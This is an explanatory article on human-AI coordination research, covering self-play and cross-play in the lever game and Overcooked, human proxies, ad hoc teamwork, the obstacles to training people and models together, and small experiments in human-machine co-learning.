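# Why people and AI models cannot be trained together, and how models are prepared to work with people instead

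## What coordination is, and what training two partners together does

Human-AI coordination is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build programs that work well with people on a shared task. The task may be playing a card game, cooking in a simulated kitchen, talking with a customer, or writing software with a programmer. Two programs can learn such a task side by side, over millions of attempts, until each has adapted to the other. A person cannot sit through that many attempts, so developers instead train models on records of what people did, with artificial partners, with simulated users, or on the reactions of real users after release. These methods substitute for joint training, in which two or more partners are trained together and each one's learning responds to the others'.

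### Policies and rewards

Many systems in this field learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. An agent, the program that acts, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. Training adjusts the policy in small steps so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The reward does not show which action was right, and it may arrive long after the action that led to it. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt, and training aims for the highest average return.

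With a second agent in the game, the return depends on both policies, and it matters a great deal whether the second agent is an opponent or a partner. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difference with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when its human opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, the agent aims for the 8 points that the best joint plan would earn, but the human takes the wrong branch and the team gets 1. An agent prepared for the best opponent loses nothing when it faces a weaker one, whereas an agent prepared for one particular partner can lose nearly everything with a different one. This asymmetry is a large part of why training agents against copies of themselves has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker.

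### One payoff, several conventions

In a fully cooperative game all partners receive the same reward. Researchers write the quantity they want to maximise as

J(π₁, π₂) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where π₁ and π₂ are the two policies, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E stands for the average over everything that chance decides. J is a single number that belongs to the pair. Since both partners want it as high as possible, they have no conflict of interest, and the whole difficulty lies in making the two policies match.

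A convention is one of several workable ways of coordinating, and it succeeds only if all partners follow it. Traffic, for example, flows equally well if everybody drives on the left or everybody drives on the right. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) summarises his 1969 account of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem among alternatives. It sustains itself because nobody gains by abandoning it alone, a state game theorists call an equilibrium. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives the example of two cooks who have practised together and may come to rely on the onions arriving from the right. If a new colleague brings them from the left, which is no worse, a cook used to the old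 arrangement may not know what to do.

Joint training searches for the π₁ and π₂ that together maximize J. If several conventions reach the maximum, each training run settles on one of them by chance. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that meet head-on and can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. A pair that trains together learns to swerve to the same side and never collides. When robots from different training runs meet, they crash half the time.

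### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear demonstration. Two players each pull one of ten levers, without seeing or talking to each other. Both get the lever's payoff if they pull the same one, and nothing otherwise. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. The levers have no labels that strangers could use to single one out, so the only lever that stands out is the one that pays 0.9.

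Let pᵢ be the probability that the first player pulls lever i, qᵢ the probability that the second player does, and rᵢ what the lever pays. The shared objective is then

J = r₁p₁q₁ + r₂p₂q₂ + … + r₁₀p₁₀q₁₀

Suppose both players start by choosing evenly, with probability 0.1 for each lever. Their average reward is 9 × 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.099. The formula gives the first player's gain from leaning towards lever i as rᵢqᵢ, the lever's reward times the chance that the partner chooses it. This is 0.1 for each of the nine good levers and 0.09 for the tenth, so training begins by moving both players away from the tenth lever.

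The nine good levers are tied at first, but a small chance difference in the learners' random starting numbers or in the early rounds will break the tie. Suppose it leaves the second player pulling lever four with probability 0.12. Lever four is now worth more to the first player than any other, so the first player shifts towards it. That shift makes lever four more valuable to the second player, who shifts too, and the process continues until both pull lever four every time and earn 1. In another training run, the same process can end at lever seven.

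If we pair one player from each of two such runs, each always pulls the good lever it learned in training, which is equally likely to be any of the nine. The chance that both pull the same lever is 9 × (1/9 × 1/9) = 1/9, so the expected reward is about 0.11. In eight pairings out of nine, the players earn nothing however often they play, because neither has learned to do anything else.

| Who plays | Chance of pulling the same lever | Expected reward |
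|---|---|---|
| Two players from one training run | 1 | 1.0 |
| One player from each of two runs | 1/9 | 0.11 |
| Two players who choose evenly among all ten | 1/10 | 0.099 |
| Two players who both pull the 0.9 lever | 1 | 0.9 |
| One player from a training run, one who pulls the 0.9 lever | 0 | 0 |

Hu and colleagues ran the experiment with 30 different seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Agents that had trained together earned 1.0 with each other but failed with agents from other runs. Agents trained with the researchers' own method, Other-Play, settled on the 0.9 lever. Hu and colleagues note that this is the only lever agents would never choose after ordinary joint training for team performance.

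Two fully trained players from separate runs therefore score barely better together than if they had pulled levers at random. The training still worked as intended, since each run found a pair that could not be improved. Run A trains its two players to match each other by maximising J(π₁ᴬ, π₂ᴬ), and run B does the same by maximising J(π₁ᴮ, π₂ᴮ). When a player from A meets a player from B, their score is J(π₁ᴬ, π₂ᴮ), which was not measured in either run.

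Self-play, the most common form of joint training, means training an agent with copies of itself as partners. Cross-play means testing an agent with partners it did not train with. A much higher score in self-play than in cross-play is the usual sign that an agent's skill depends on a private convention.

People would probably do better than 0.11 at a real row of levers, because real levers have positions and colours, and many people might try the first one. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two friends who have lost each other in New York should meet. People can answer such questions because they share a background that makes some options stand out. Hu and colleagues deliberately leave this background out of their game. An agent that has only played with its own copies is in much the same position, since its reward never depended on what would stand out to a person.

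### Substitutes for a human partner

If the partner's policy is fixed, only one side has to learn, and the problem becomes much easier. A best response is the policy that earns the most with a given partner, meaning the π₁ that makes J(π₁, π₂) largest while π₂ stays the same. Suppose a partner pulls the third lever, one of the good ones, in six rounds out of ten and the 0.9 lever in the other four. The best response is always to pull the third lever, which earns 0.6 a round on average, while always pulling the 0.9 lever earns 0.36. Hu and colleagues point out that anyone who could predict exactly what people will do in every situation could coordinate with them by computing a best response to the prediction.

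The simplest way to get such a prediction is behaviour cloning, which uses records of people acting to train a model to predict what a person would do next. Carroll and colleagues treat this as a classification problem. The model receives a description of the current situation and gives a probability for each possible action, and training raises the probability of the action the recorded person took. Training uses no reward, so the model learns people's mistakes along with their skills. This is an advantage here because a partner has to deal with those mistakes too.

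A model that has learned from records of human play can take a person's place as a partner, and researchers call it a human proxy. Another agent can learn a best response to the proxy in training, or researchers can use the proxy in testing to estimate cheaply how well an agent would do with people. Carroll and colleagues made separate proxies for training and testing from separate sets of recordings, so that agents were not tested with the partner they had trained with. Proxies are attractive mainly because they save money. Fukushima and Puphal observe that researchers increasingly test agents with them because testing with people is expensive.

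Clones are known to do poorly in situations that their recordings do not contain. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) therefore trained their clones further with reinforcement learning, adding a penalty for departing from the cloned policy's choices. The resulting proxies were stronger players, and the penalty kept their style close to that of the people in the records. This is still a compromise, because less of a proxy's behaviour comes from people as the reward shapes it more.

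In conversation, the corresponding substitute is a user simulator, a language model (the kind of text-producing program behind chat assistants) that writes the user's side of a conversation with an assistant. A simulator may be trained on records of real users, or it may only be instructed to act like a user, so that nothing ensures that it behaves like any particular person.

### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

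Research on partners who have never met goes under two names, and the difference affects what we can learn about people from an experiment. The older name is ad hoc teamwork. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, set it as a challenge to the field, using the example of a footballer who joins a pick-up game in a foreign country without speaking the language. They proposed a test in which the experimenter draws a team at random from a pool of players who can do the task, replaces a random member with the candidate, and records the score. The candidate has to take the other players as they are. The experimenter repeats this many times with two candidates, and the one with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate.

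Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, list three assumptions that define ad hoc teamwork. First, the agent cannot train with its teammates or agree on roles with them beforehand. Second, it cannot control their policies, and although they may learn and adapt, it cannot change how they do so. Third, the agent and its teammates share an objective, though some may also have private aims that do not conflict with it. These assumptions fairly describe the situation when a person works with an AI model.

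Zero-shot coordination, in the strict sense, assumes more about the partner. Hu and colleagues imagine several firms building self-driving cars that will meet on the road. The firms can agree in advance on a learning method, but not on the strategies it produces. Treutlein and colleagues describe the corresponding test: each player trains a complete team with the agreed method, keeps one member, and has it play with the agents the other players kept. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) adds that the players must not agree on random seeds, because identical seeds could make the separate runs copies of each other and so remove the problem.

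The lever game shows how ad hoc teamwork differs from zero-shot coordination. As Treutlein and colleagues note, an ad hoc agent that expects partners from ordinary self-play should pull one of the nine good levers at random, which earns 0.11 on average. An agent built for zero-shot coordination should pull the 0.9 lever, which would earn nothing with a self-play partner, because it can expect its partner to have worked through the same problem in the same way.

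Researchers distinguish zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamwork in different ways. Dizdarević and colleagues do so by training method. In their definition, zero-shot partners are trained with the same algorithm, while ad hoc partners may come from anywhere and include people. Mirsky and colleagues count zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all partners have identical rewards. Under either definition, a human partner is an ad hoc teammate, since nobody trained the person with the agent's algorithm.

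Hu and colleagues give a practical reason for researchers interested in human partners to study zero-shot coordination. If agents trained by the same method with different seeds cannot work with each other, they are unlikely to work with agents from other methods, let alone with people, so cross-play between seeds is an easy first filter. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, agree that passing this filter is necessary but say it is not sufficient. In the lever game, for example, a method that always pulls the 0.9 lever has excellent cross-play between its own runs but scores nothing with a person who prefers the third lever. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) therefore reports cross-play with partners from other training methods separately, which is a harder test but still doesn't involve people.

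Researchers also disagree about how much strangers may settle in advance. Treutlein and colleagues showed that a rule allowing partners to agree only on an algorithm has a loophole, because the algorithm can include an arbitrary tie-breaking rule that acts as a private convention. They would let partners share high-level ideas but no seeds, parameters or code. Chirra and colleagues would allow partners to agree on conventions, because people often do so before they start. For example, footballers who have just met decide who will play in goal, which takes a moment's talk and no practice. This approach seems more realistic for work with people, at least where the partners can talk first and the convention is easy to put into words.

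Agents can adjust during play in either setting. A policy can respond to everything the agent has seen so far, so an agent whose policy no longer changes may still treat two partners differently. Suppose the lever game runs for many rounds and each player can see what the other pulled. Treutlein and colleagues mention a 1999 method of Boutilier's in which players choose at random among equally good actions until they match, then repeat those actions. With nine good levers, the first match takes nine rounds on average. It would be quicker for one player to keep pulling the same lever while the other copies, which guarantees a match by the second round. But if both copy, they swap levers forever, so they also need a convention for who leads.

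## What stops a person from being the second learner

A person would make a good second learner in the lever game, because almost anybody who saw the other player pull lever four a few times would pull it too. Most tasks that interest developers take far more rounds to learn, and training with a human partner raises difficulties that training with a second program does not.

Many of the figures below come from a version of Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen, that Carroll and colleagues simplified for research. Two players move around a small grid, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps while the soup cooks, then plate and deliver it. Both get the same reward for each soup. At every step, a player moves in one of four directions, stands still, or interacts with whatever is in front of them.

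### Training takes more rounds than a person can play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained each of their agents for a billion steps. The people who later tested the agents played 300-step games that lasted a minute, which is five steps a second. At that speed, one agent's training would take

1,000,000,000 ÷ 5 = 200,000,000 seconds ≈ 55,600 hours ≈ 6.3 years

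of play without sleep. Somebody who worked 2,000 hours a year would need almost 28 years.

A person playing nonstop at seven steps a second would need about 4.5 years to play a billion steps, and people in these studies played more slowly. Participants in *CooT* (2025) took about five steps a second, and the game in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) allowed at most four. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), a 400-step game took three to six minutes, depending on how long people thought, which is between one and a little over two steps a second.

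Training lengths vary much more than playing speeds. Carroll and colleagues trained a small population of agents for 5 to 11 million steps each, depending on the kitchen. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) used 500 million steps, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used 3 billion per agent.

| Work | Steps per agent | Hours at five steps a second | Unbroken play |
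|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 5 to 11 million | 278 to 611 | 12 to 25 days |
| *Controllable Complementarity* | 500 million | 27,800 | 3.2 years |
| Strouse and colleagues | 1 billion | 55,600 | 6.3 years |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 billion | 167,000 | 19 years |

Programs reach these numbers easily. Zhang and colleagues ran 4,096 kitchens at once, at around 30,000 steps a second, and each stage of training took about a day. A human partner would slow this down. In the experiments for *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), the agent waited seven idle steps before each move, because people felt uncomfortable with a much faster partner and could contribute little to the score.

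Sharing the work among many people would give the agent plenty of human partners but no second learner, because nobody would learn alongside it for more than a tiny part of its training. The 114 participants in the study by Strouse and colleagues each played 6,000 steps and earned $10.74 on average. A billion steps would take about 167,000 such sessions and cost $1.8 million in pay, which a large AI company could afford. But each participant would play for only 20 minutes, and nearly all would be beginners.

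The number of steps also depends on current methods and could fall. The shortest training in the table takes 278 hours, or about seven working weeks, which would be tedious but possible for a person.

### Nobody can copy or rewind a person

Reinforcement learning works by comparing the results of different actions, and chance makes single comparisons unreliable. Suppose an agent holding an onion can either carry it around a counter or pass it across to its partner. Passing it produces 0.1 more soups per game on average, but the total varies from game to game with a standard deviation of one soup. If the agent tries each option in n games, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). Reducing that error to 0.05 soups, half the average difference, takes 800 games with each option.

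A simulator can save the game at the moment of choice and start all 1,600 games from that point at the same time. With a person, 1,600 one-minute games take 27 hours and settle only one choice. By the end, all that practice has changed how the person plays with the agent.

Much of the speed of modern training comes from such copies. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) measured about 4,500 steps a second for one simulated kitchen and 5.6 million for 1,024 kitchens running side by side. Their software for online experiments can also rewind a game when a player's keypress arrives late. It returns to the last confirmed state and recomputes the steps since then, but the player still remembers what they saw.

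The same problem arises in conversation. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained chat assistants with GRPO, an algorithm that has the assistant attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the others. A simulated user can open the same conversation many times with no memory of the previous attempts, but a real user would remember them and probably lose patience.

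Researchers can also save copies of a model partner at different stages of learning, whereas a person who has learned a task cannot become a beginner at it again. Strouse and colleagues saved three versions of each of their 32 training partners (untrained, half-trained and fully trained), and the final agent practised with all of them.

### The person learns by their own rule

When two programs train together, each has a set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its policy. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets, a simple form of joint training repeats these updates:

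θ₁ ← θ₁ + α × (gradient of J with respect to θ₁)

θ₂ ← θ₂ + α × (gradient of J with respect to θ₂)

The gradient is the direction in which a small change in the weights raises the shared return J fastest, and α sets the size of the change. The trainer chooses α, can stop either learner at any time, and knows that both learners are trying to raise J. If the second learner is a person, the trainer no longer controls the update in the second line. People change their behaviour by a rule that nobody can write down and that differs from person to person, and they may have an aim other than raising J, such as finishing early.

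Joint training requires both partners to learn, so each has to adapt while the other is changing. Two programs usually reach stable strategies because both change in small steps towards the same objective. A person can change strategy completely after one round, or never, while a model may need thousands of games to change noticeably, so the person is likely to do most of the adapting. In one of the kitchens, Carroll and colleagues saw agents trained in self-play keep to a particular route for delivering soup, even when somebody was standing in the way. People worked this out and moved aside.

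McDonald and Gonzalez compared 18 pairs of people with 23 people who played with an unchanging agent. Over 20 games, the pairs of people improved steadily, while the teams with an agent showed no significant improvement. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the agent could do most of the task alone, so whatever its partners learned hardly affected the score. The result therefore may not mean that the agent's inability to learn held those teams back.

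A model that treats a changing person as fixed can also make coordination worse. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studies a kitchen in which two partners must settle on one of three recipes without talking. If each starts with a different recipe and then switches to the other's, their recipes will still differ, for the same reason that two lever players fail to match when both copy. Biswas and colleagues warn that such teams may oscillate or drift without agreeing.

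Biswas and colleagues address this by training in layers. They start with simple partners that follow fixed rules, then train a second group to adapt to them. The final agent trains with this second group, whose weights are now fixed but which still responds to what the agent does. The agent therefore practices with adaptive partners without two learners changing their weights at once. The approach depends on people adapting roughly as the second group does, by reasoning about what their partner will do, and Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people may not.

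### One model has millions of partners

Joint training fits two partners to each other, but a commercial assistant usually has one set of weights for all its users. Training on everybody's data therefore maximises an average:

average return = Σ (share of users of type u) × J(π, type u)

Here π is the model's policy, and the sum runs over all types of user. Suppose 70% of people always pull lever three and 30% always pull lever seven, and the model earns 1 whenever it pulls the same lever as the person. If the model must always pull the same lever, its best choice is lever three. Over ten rounds this earns 7 on average across all users, but people in the minority get nothing. Their data push the model towards lever seven, but the majority's data push it more strongly towards lever three.

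Separate weights for each user would solve this, but one person supplies little data. Somebody who played Overcooked for an hour a day at five steps a second would produce 18,000 steps a day, or 6.6 million a year. That yearly total is near the low end of what Carroll and colleagues' agents needed.

A model can adapt to a person more easily by using memory than by changing its weights. Suppose the model pulls lever three in the first round and from then on repeats whatever the user pulled. It earns 0.7 on average in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for an average total of 9.7. A chat assistant can adapt in a similar way using its context, the text it receives with each request, which may include the conversation so far and notes from earlier conversations.

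Zhang and colleagues studied the network of an agent that adapts like this. The network keeps a running summary of the game, and they trained a simple classifier to predict from this summary whether the partner was early, midway or late in training. The classifier did better than chance, and its accuracy rose as the game went on. The agent also behaved differently depending on the partner's skill. In one situation, it was holding an onion, and one pot needed one more onion while a nearer pot needed two. With a skilled partner, it used the nearer pot and left the last onion to the partner. With a weak partner, it used the farther pot, so that at least one soup would cook.

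When people took the partner's place, the classifier's estimates matched their reported experience only loosely. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agent's memory captures a partner's general skill level but little about what that partner intends. Memory can therefore provide some of the benefit of joint training. But training has already fixed how the model adapts by the time the user arrives, so a user unlike any training partner may benefit little.

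### People's reactions make a poor reward

A simulator can reward an agent after every step. Strouse and colleagues gave their agents 20 points for each soup, plus one point for each tomato put into a pot so that agents early in training had something to learn from. They asked people for feedback much less often. Once every two games, or 600 steps, participants said on a five-point scale which of their last two partners they preferred. Each answer carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information, so the ten answers from a whole session carry at most 23 bits about 6,000 steps of play.

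People's ratings also come late. Someone who disliked a partner may have been reacting to one collision 400 steps earlier, but researchers cannot tell that from the rating. Reactions outside experiments are even harder to interpret, because a user who stops replying to a chat assistant may have got what they wanted or given up.

Some reactions have little to do with the task. Carroll and colleagues noticed that many participants did not try to cook but watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to find out what would make it fail. They removed 41 games before their main analysis. With those games included, the advantage of their human-aware agent over the self-play agent fell just short of statistical significance.

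People also bring their own preferences to a task, and a trainer who uses only the score as the reward will miss some of them. Two programs in joint training are both trained to maximize J, because their designers made J their reward. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), people preferred an agent that had trained in many different kitchens, although another agent earned higher scores with them. The preferred agent collided with them less, which seems to have mattered more to them than a slightly higher score.

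### The first policies are bad ones

An agent that learns from scratch begins by acting at random, and in joint training a person has to work with it while it does. This is boring in a cooking game, but it could do harm in a car or a medical conversation. Suh and colleagues list avoiding the risks of undertrained models as one advantage of simulated users. The risk continues after early training, because a learner sometimes has to try an action that looks worse to find out whether it is better.

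A skilled partner can also hinder learning. Carroll and colleagues found that, in most kitchens, agents trained with a competent human model from the start never became good players, because the model earned the reward alone. They therefore trained the agents in self-play first and introduced the human model gradually. A helpful human expert might well have the same effect on a beginner.

This problem is smaller for language models, because they learn a great deal from text before anyone uses them. Consent and privacy are still concerns. The participants in *PECAN* (2023) read and signed a statement before a session of about 40 minutes. Strouse and colleagues obtained informed consent after an ethics committee had reviewed their study, and they give the cost and possible privacy concerns of human data as reasons for training without it. People use a commercial product to get something done,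 and their conversations may contain information about others who never gave consent. Some companies still train on live use, including Cursor, which makes a code editor.

### Records of users go out of date

A record of human behaviour shows how people responded to the partner they had at the time. In a conversation, the user's next message depends on what the assistant has just written. Once training changes the assistant's replies, users face situations that the record covers poorly or not at all. The record is then no longer on-policy data, meaning data produced by the version of the model now being trained.

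Suh and colleagues trained a user simulator on part of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chat assistants. That part covers only OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, from April 2023 to May 2024. Users of those models may have learned to split a job into small requests, and a simulator trained on their conversations would keep doing so even if users of a newer model hand over the whole job at once. Suh and colleagues therefore built a second simulator from conversations with other models in a different period, and used it only for testing.

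Records of games stay useful longer because the rules don't change. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues still built their human proxies from recordings that Carroll and colleagues released with their 2019 work. But those recordings show people playing with other people, so they don't show how people react to an AI partner. The same is true of the roughly 148,000 games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, that Dizdarević and colleagues used to build their proxies.

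Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically recording new games between people and the current agent, and retraining the human model on those games. Each round would need more of people's time and fresh consent. If the same people returned each round, this would amount to a slow form of joint training, because they would learn from each version of the agent and the next version would learn from them.

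### Why training on human ratings is not joint training

Developers of chat assistants already use people in training, but the people are not being trained themselves. In a common procedure, the assistant writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the assistant.

Suh and colleagues describe the user of an assistant as the environment's transition function, the rule that turns the present situation and the assistant's action into the next situation. The person in this procedure does not play that part, because they only judge an answer and the exchange ends there. A partner would do something in response that the assistant must then deal with.

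Raters' choices affect what the assistant learns. Suppose somebody asks for help with a wedding speech. One possible reply is a complete speech, and another is a question about how the speaker knows the couple. A rater may well choose the speech because it looks more useful. The question may be better for the person giving the speech, since their answer would make the next draft much more personal. The rater never answers the question, so the rating doesn't account for that benefit.

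People can also rate a whole conversation or game they took part in, as the participants in Strouse and colleagues' study did. Those participants were real partners and could learn from one game to the next, but the agents had finished training and were no longer learning from them. Joint training needs a person who acts in the task and learns from the model while the model learns from them.

### Three readings of "cannot"

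The claim that people and models cannot be trained together can mean at least three things: that joint training is impossible in principle, that it is impossible at the scale current methods need, or that developers do not currently do it. The obstacles support some of these readings better than others.

| Obstacle | Reading it supports best | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Too many rounds | Scale | Methods that learn from far fewer steps |
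| No copies or rewinding | Scale | Good models of individual people |
| The person's own way of learning | In principle, but only for guarantees | Knowledge of how people adapt |
| One model for millions of people | Scale | Memory, or separate weights for each user |
| Sparse, late and noisy reactions | Practice | Better ways to measure what users want |
| Bad early policies, consent and privacy | Practice | Competent starting models and willing participants |
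| Records that go out of date | Practice | Regular new recordings |

The best argument that people and AI models cannot be trained together, even in principle, is a 2022 result by Loftin and Oliehoek. As Biswas and colleagues report it, no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner in a repeated coordination game. Those partners include perverse ones that no actual person resembles, so the result leaves open whether an algorithm can succeed with real people. It also applies to two programs as much as to a program and a person. Loftin and Oliehoek propose a way around it, in which one partner reasons about how the other adapts.

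The fact that people cannot be copied does not rule them out as second learners either. Two people can learn to dance together without copies of each other, so copies speed up learning but are not required for it. Small experiments have also produced mutual learning between people and machines. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of such work, includes studies of rehabilitation robots and of devices that people control with signals from their muscles.

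The argument from scale is much stronger. A volunteer who played for a 40-hour working week at five steps a second would complete 720,000 steps. That is about a seventh of the shortest training in the table of playing times and about 1/1,400 of what Strouse and colleagues used. A method that needed only that many steps would remove much of the obstacle, at least for one person and one kitchen. Agreeing on conventions beforehand, as Chirra and colleagues would allow, could also help, since a sentence can sometimes replace thousands of practice rounds.

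The remaining obstacles are largely cost and choice, and they affect testing as well as training. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, expense limited the human tests to two of the five standard kitchens, in sessions of about half an hour. Researchers with similar budgets are unlikely to pay for months of joint training. A company with millions of users has a steadier supply of human partners. Its harder problems are deciding what to count as success and determining what its users have agreed to.

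## Small experiments in which a person and a machine learned together

In a few laboratory tasks, a person and a machine have learned at the same time and ended up working well together. The tasks are far simpler than what people ask of a chat assistant, and the machines are tiny, but the experiments give some idea of what joint training needs.

### Swapping jobs with a robot

Human teams sometimes train by swapping jobs, so that each member knows what the others need. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, tried this with an industrial robot. A person places screws in three positions and the robot drills them. Some people like to place all the screws first, while others want each screw drilled before they place the next. Each of the 36 participants described their preferred order, and the researchers then started the robot with a clearly different plan.

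The robot kept two tables. One estimated what the person would do next in each state of the workbench, and the other gave a reward for each drilling action in each state. Training took place in a virtual workshop and alternated between two phases. In the first, the person placed screws and the robot drilled, and the robot updated its estimates from what the person did. In the second, the robot placed screws according to those estimates and the person drilled, and each drilling action the person took raised that action's reward by a fixed amount. The robot then computed a new plan from both tables, and the cycle repeated.

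The estimates are frequencies that include a few imaginary observations representing the designer's first guess. Suppose the guess consists of two observations, one of the person placing the next screw and one of the person waiting. If the person then waits in each of three rounds, the estimated probability of waiting rises from 1/2 to (1 + 3)/(2 + 3) = 0.8. Three rounds make a large difference because there are so few states to learn about.

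A comparison group rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad instead of swapping jobs with it. After training, participants marked what they wanted the robot to do at each step. The robot's plan matched 96% of these choices in the cross-training group and 75% in the rating group.

The participants then did the task with the real robot. Nikolaidis and Shah measured how smoothly the teams worked for the 20 people who preferred to place the next screw while the robot drilled the previous one. After cross-training, person and robot moved at the same time for an average of 5.4 seconds, compared with 3.2 in the rating group, an increase of 71%. People waited an average of 7.2 seconds for the robot, compared with 10.2 in the rating group, a decrease of 29%. Nikolaidis and Shah report this decrease as 41%, which is actually how much longer the rating group waited.

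Part of the advantage may come from the kind of information the robot received. A person who drills a screw shows the robot what to do, whereas a bad rating only rules out one action. It's also unclear how much the people learned. Of the 36 participants, 28 kept the same preference throughout, so most of the agreement probably came from the robot adapting to the person.

### Tilting a tray together

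In *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues (2020) built a game that neither partner could win alone. A robot arm held a square tray, and the players had to roll a ball through a gap between two walls and into a hole near one corner. The person controlled one axis of tilt by turning a smaller tray in their hands, and a learning agent controlled the other axis.

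The agent acted five times a second. It lost a point for every step and gained ten for reaching the hole. Seven participants made 80 attempts each, and an attempt lasted at most 40 seconds. Each participant therefore played for at most 53 minutes, or 16,000 steps, about 1/300 of the shortest Overcooked training described earlier.

Training could be this short partly because the agent was so small. Its policy network had two layers of 32 units, or about 1,400 weights. The agent also stored recent steps, including the person's moves, and learned from them more than once. One of the system's designers had also trained it beforehand for about 15 minutes, enough for it to send the ball roughly towards the goal but not past the walls.

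In a pilot study, ten people each started with an untrained agent. After 15 attempts and some further training of the agent on the stored steps, five people played about as well with their agent as with a human expert. The other five did worse. They had reached the hole at most once in the first 500 steps, so their agents had almost no successes to learn from.

In the main study, three of the seven participants ended up playing consistently well with their own agent, two were middling and two played badly. Shafti and colleagues then froze the agents and had everybody play with four agents that other people had trained, without telling them which was which. The three successful players did significantly worse with one of these agents than with their own. Three of the weaker players did better with that agent than with their own, and one of the two worst players matched the best scores in the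 study when paired with another agent.

To see why, Shafti and colleagues fed each agent about 1.27 million combinations of ball and tray positions and speeds, and compared the actions the agents chose. People generally played better with an unfamiliar agent the more its actions resembled those of their own agent. This fits a private convention like the one in the lever game, but formed between a person and a machine in less than an hour.

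A person and a machine that learn together can also settle on a bad strategy. The two worst players' agents changed most around the walls, where the starting policy was already good, and least near the hole, where it was clumsy. The study had no group that practised with an unchanging agent, so it doesn't show how much of the players' improvement depended on the agent learning too.

### A muscle interface that learns with its user

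Electrodes on the forearm can pick up the electrical activity of muscles, and a program called a decoder can turn that activity into commands. Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, had 14 people use this method to follow a moving target with a cursor. The decoder was a 2 × 64 grid of numbers that converted the signals from 64 electrodes into the cursor's horizontal and vertical speed.

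About every 20 seconds, the program calculated which decoder would have done best over the previous 20 seconds and mixed it with the current one. The new decoder was 75% current decoder and 25% best fit in the slow condition, and 25% current decoder and 75% best fit in the fast condition. After three updates, or about a minute, 42% of the starting decoder remained in the slow condition and less than 2% in the fast one.

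Participants made 16 five-minute attempts, each beginning with a randomly chosen decoder, so they might start with no control over the cursor. Their tracking improved significantly within the five minutes. It was also better in the second half of the session than in the first, with the same decoder settings. Since the decoder started afresh each time, that second improvement almost certainly came from the participants.

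### When two learners settle

Two learners who correct the same error can easily overcorrect. Suppose a user tries to move a cursor 10 cm through a decoder, but it moves only 8 cm. The user then pushes 25% harder. If the decoder also raises its output by 25%, the cursor moves 8 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 12.5 cm. Both then cut back by 20%, so the cursor moves 12.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 8 cm, and the cycle repeats. If only one of them had reacted, or each had made about half the correction, the cursor would have landed on or very near the target.

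Madduri uses a small game-theoretic model to work out when such a pair settles. In its simplest form, the target is at 1, the user responds to it with muscle activity E, and the decoder multiplies this by D, so the cursor lands at DE. Each learner tries to reduce the squared error plus a penalty on its own effort, whose size is λ:

user's cost = (1 − DE)² + λE²

decoder's cost = (1 − DE)² + λD²

The user and the decoder each repeatedly take a small step that lowers their own cost. If λ is between 0 and 1, they can settle with E and D both equal to √(1 − λ), or both equal to −√(1 − λ). These correspond to two conventions, in which the decoder treats a positive signal as "right" or as "left", and either works if the user adopts the same convention. In the experiment, too, the choice of starting decoder did not significantly affect tracking.

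Whether the pair reaches one of these points depends on the learning rates, a for the user and b for the decoder. For λ = 0.5, Madduri shows that both rates must lie between 0 and 1. At that value, neither learner's rate affects the limit on the other's. For other values of λ between 0 and 1, the same equations give a condition that ties the two together, for a pair already close to settling and with both rates still between 0 and 1:

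(1 − a)(1 − b) > (1 − 2λ)² × a × b

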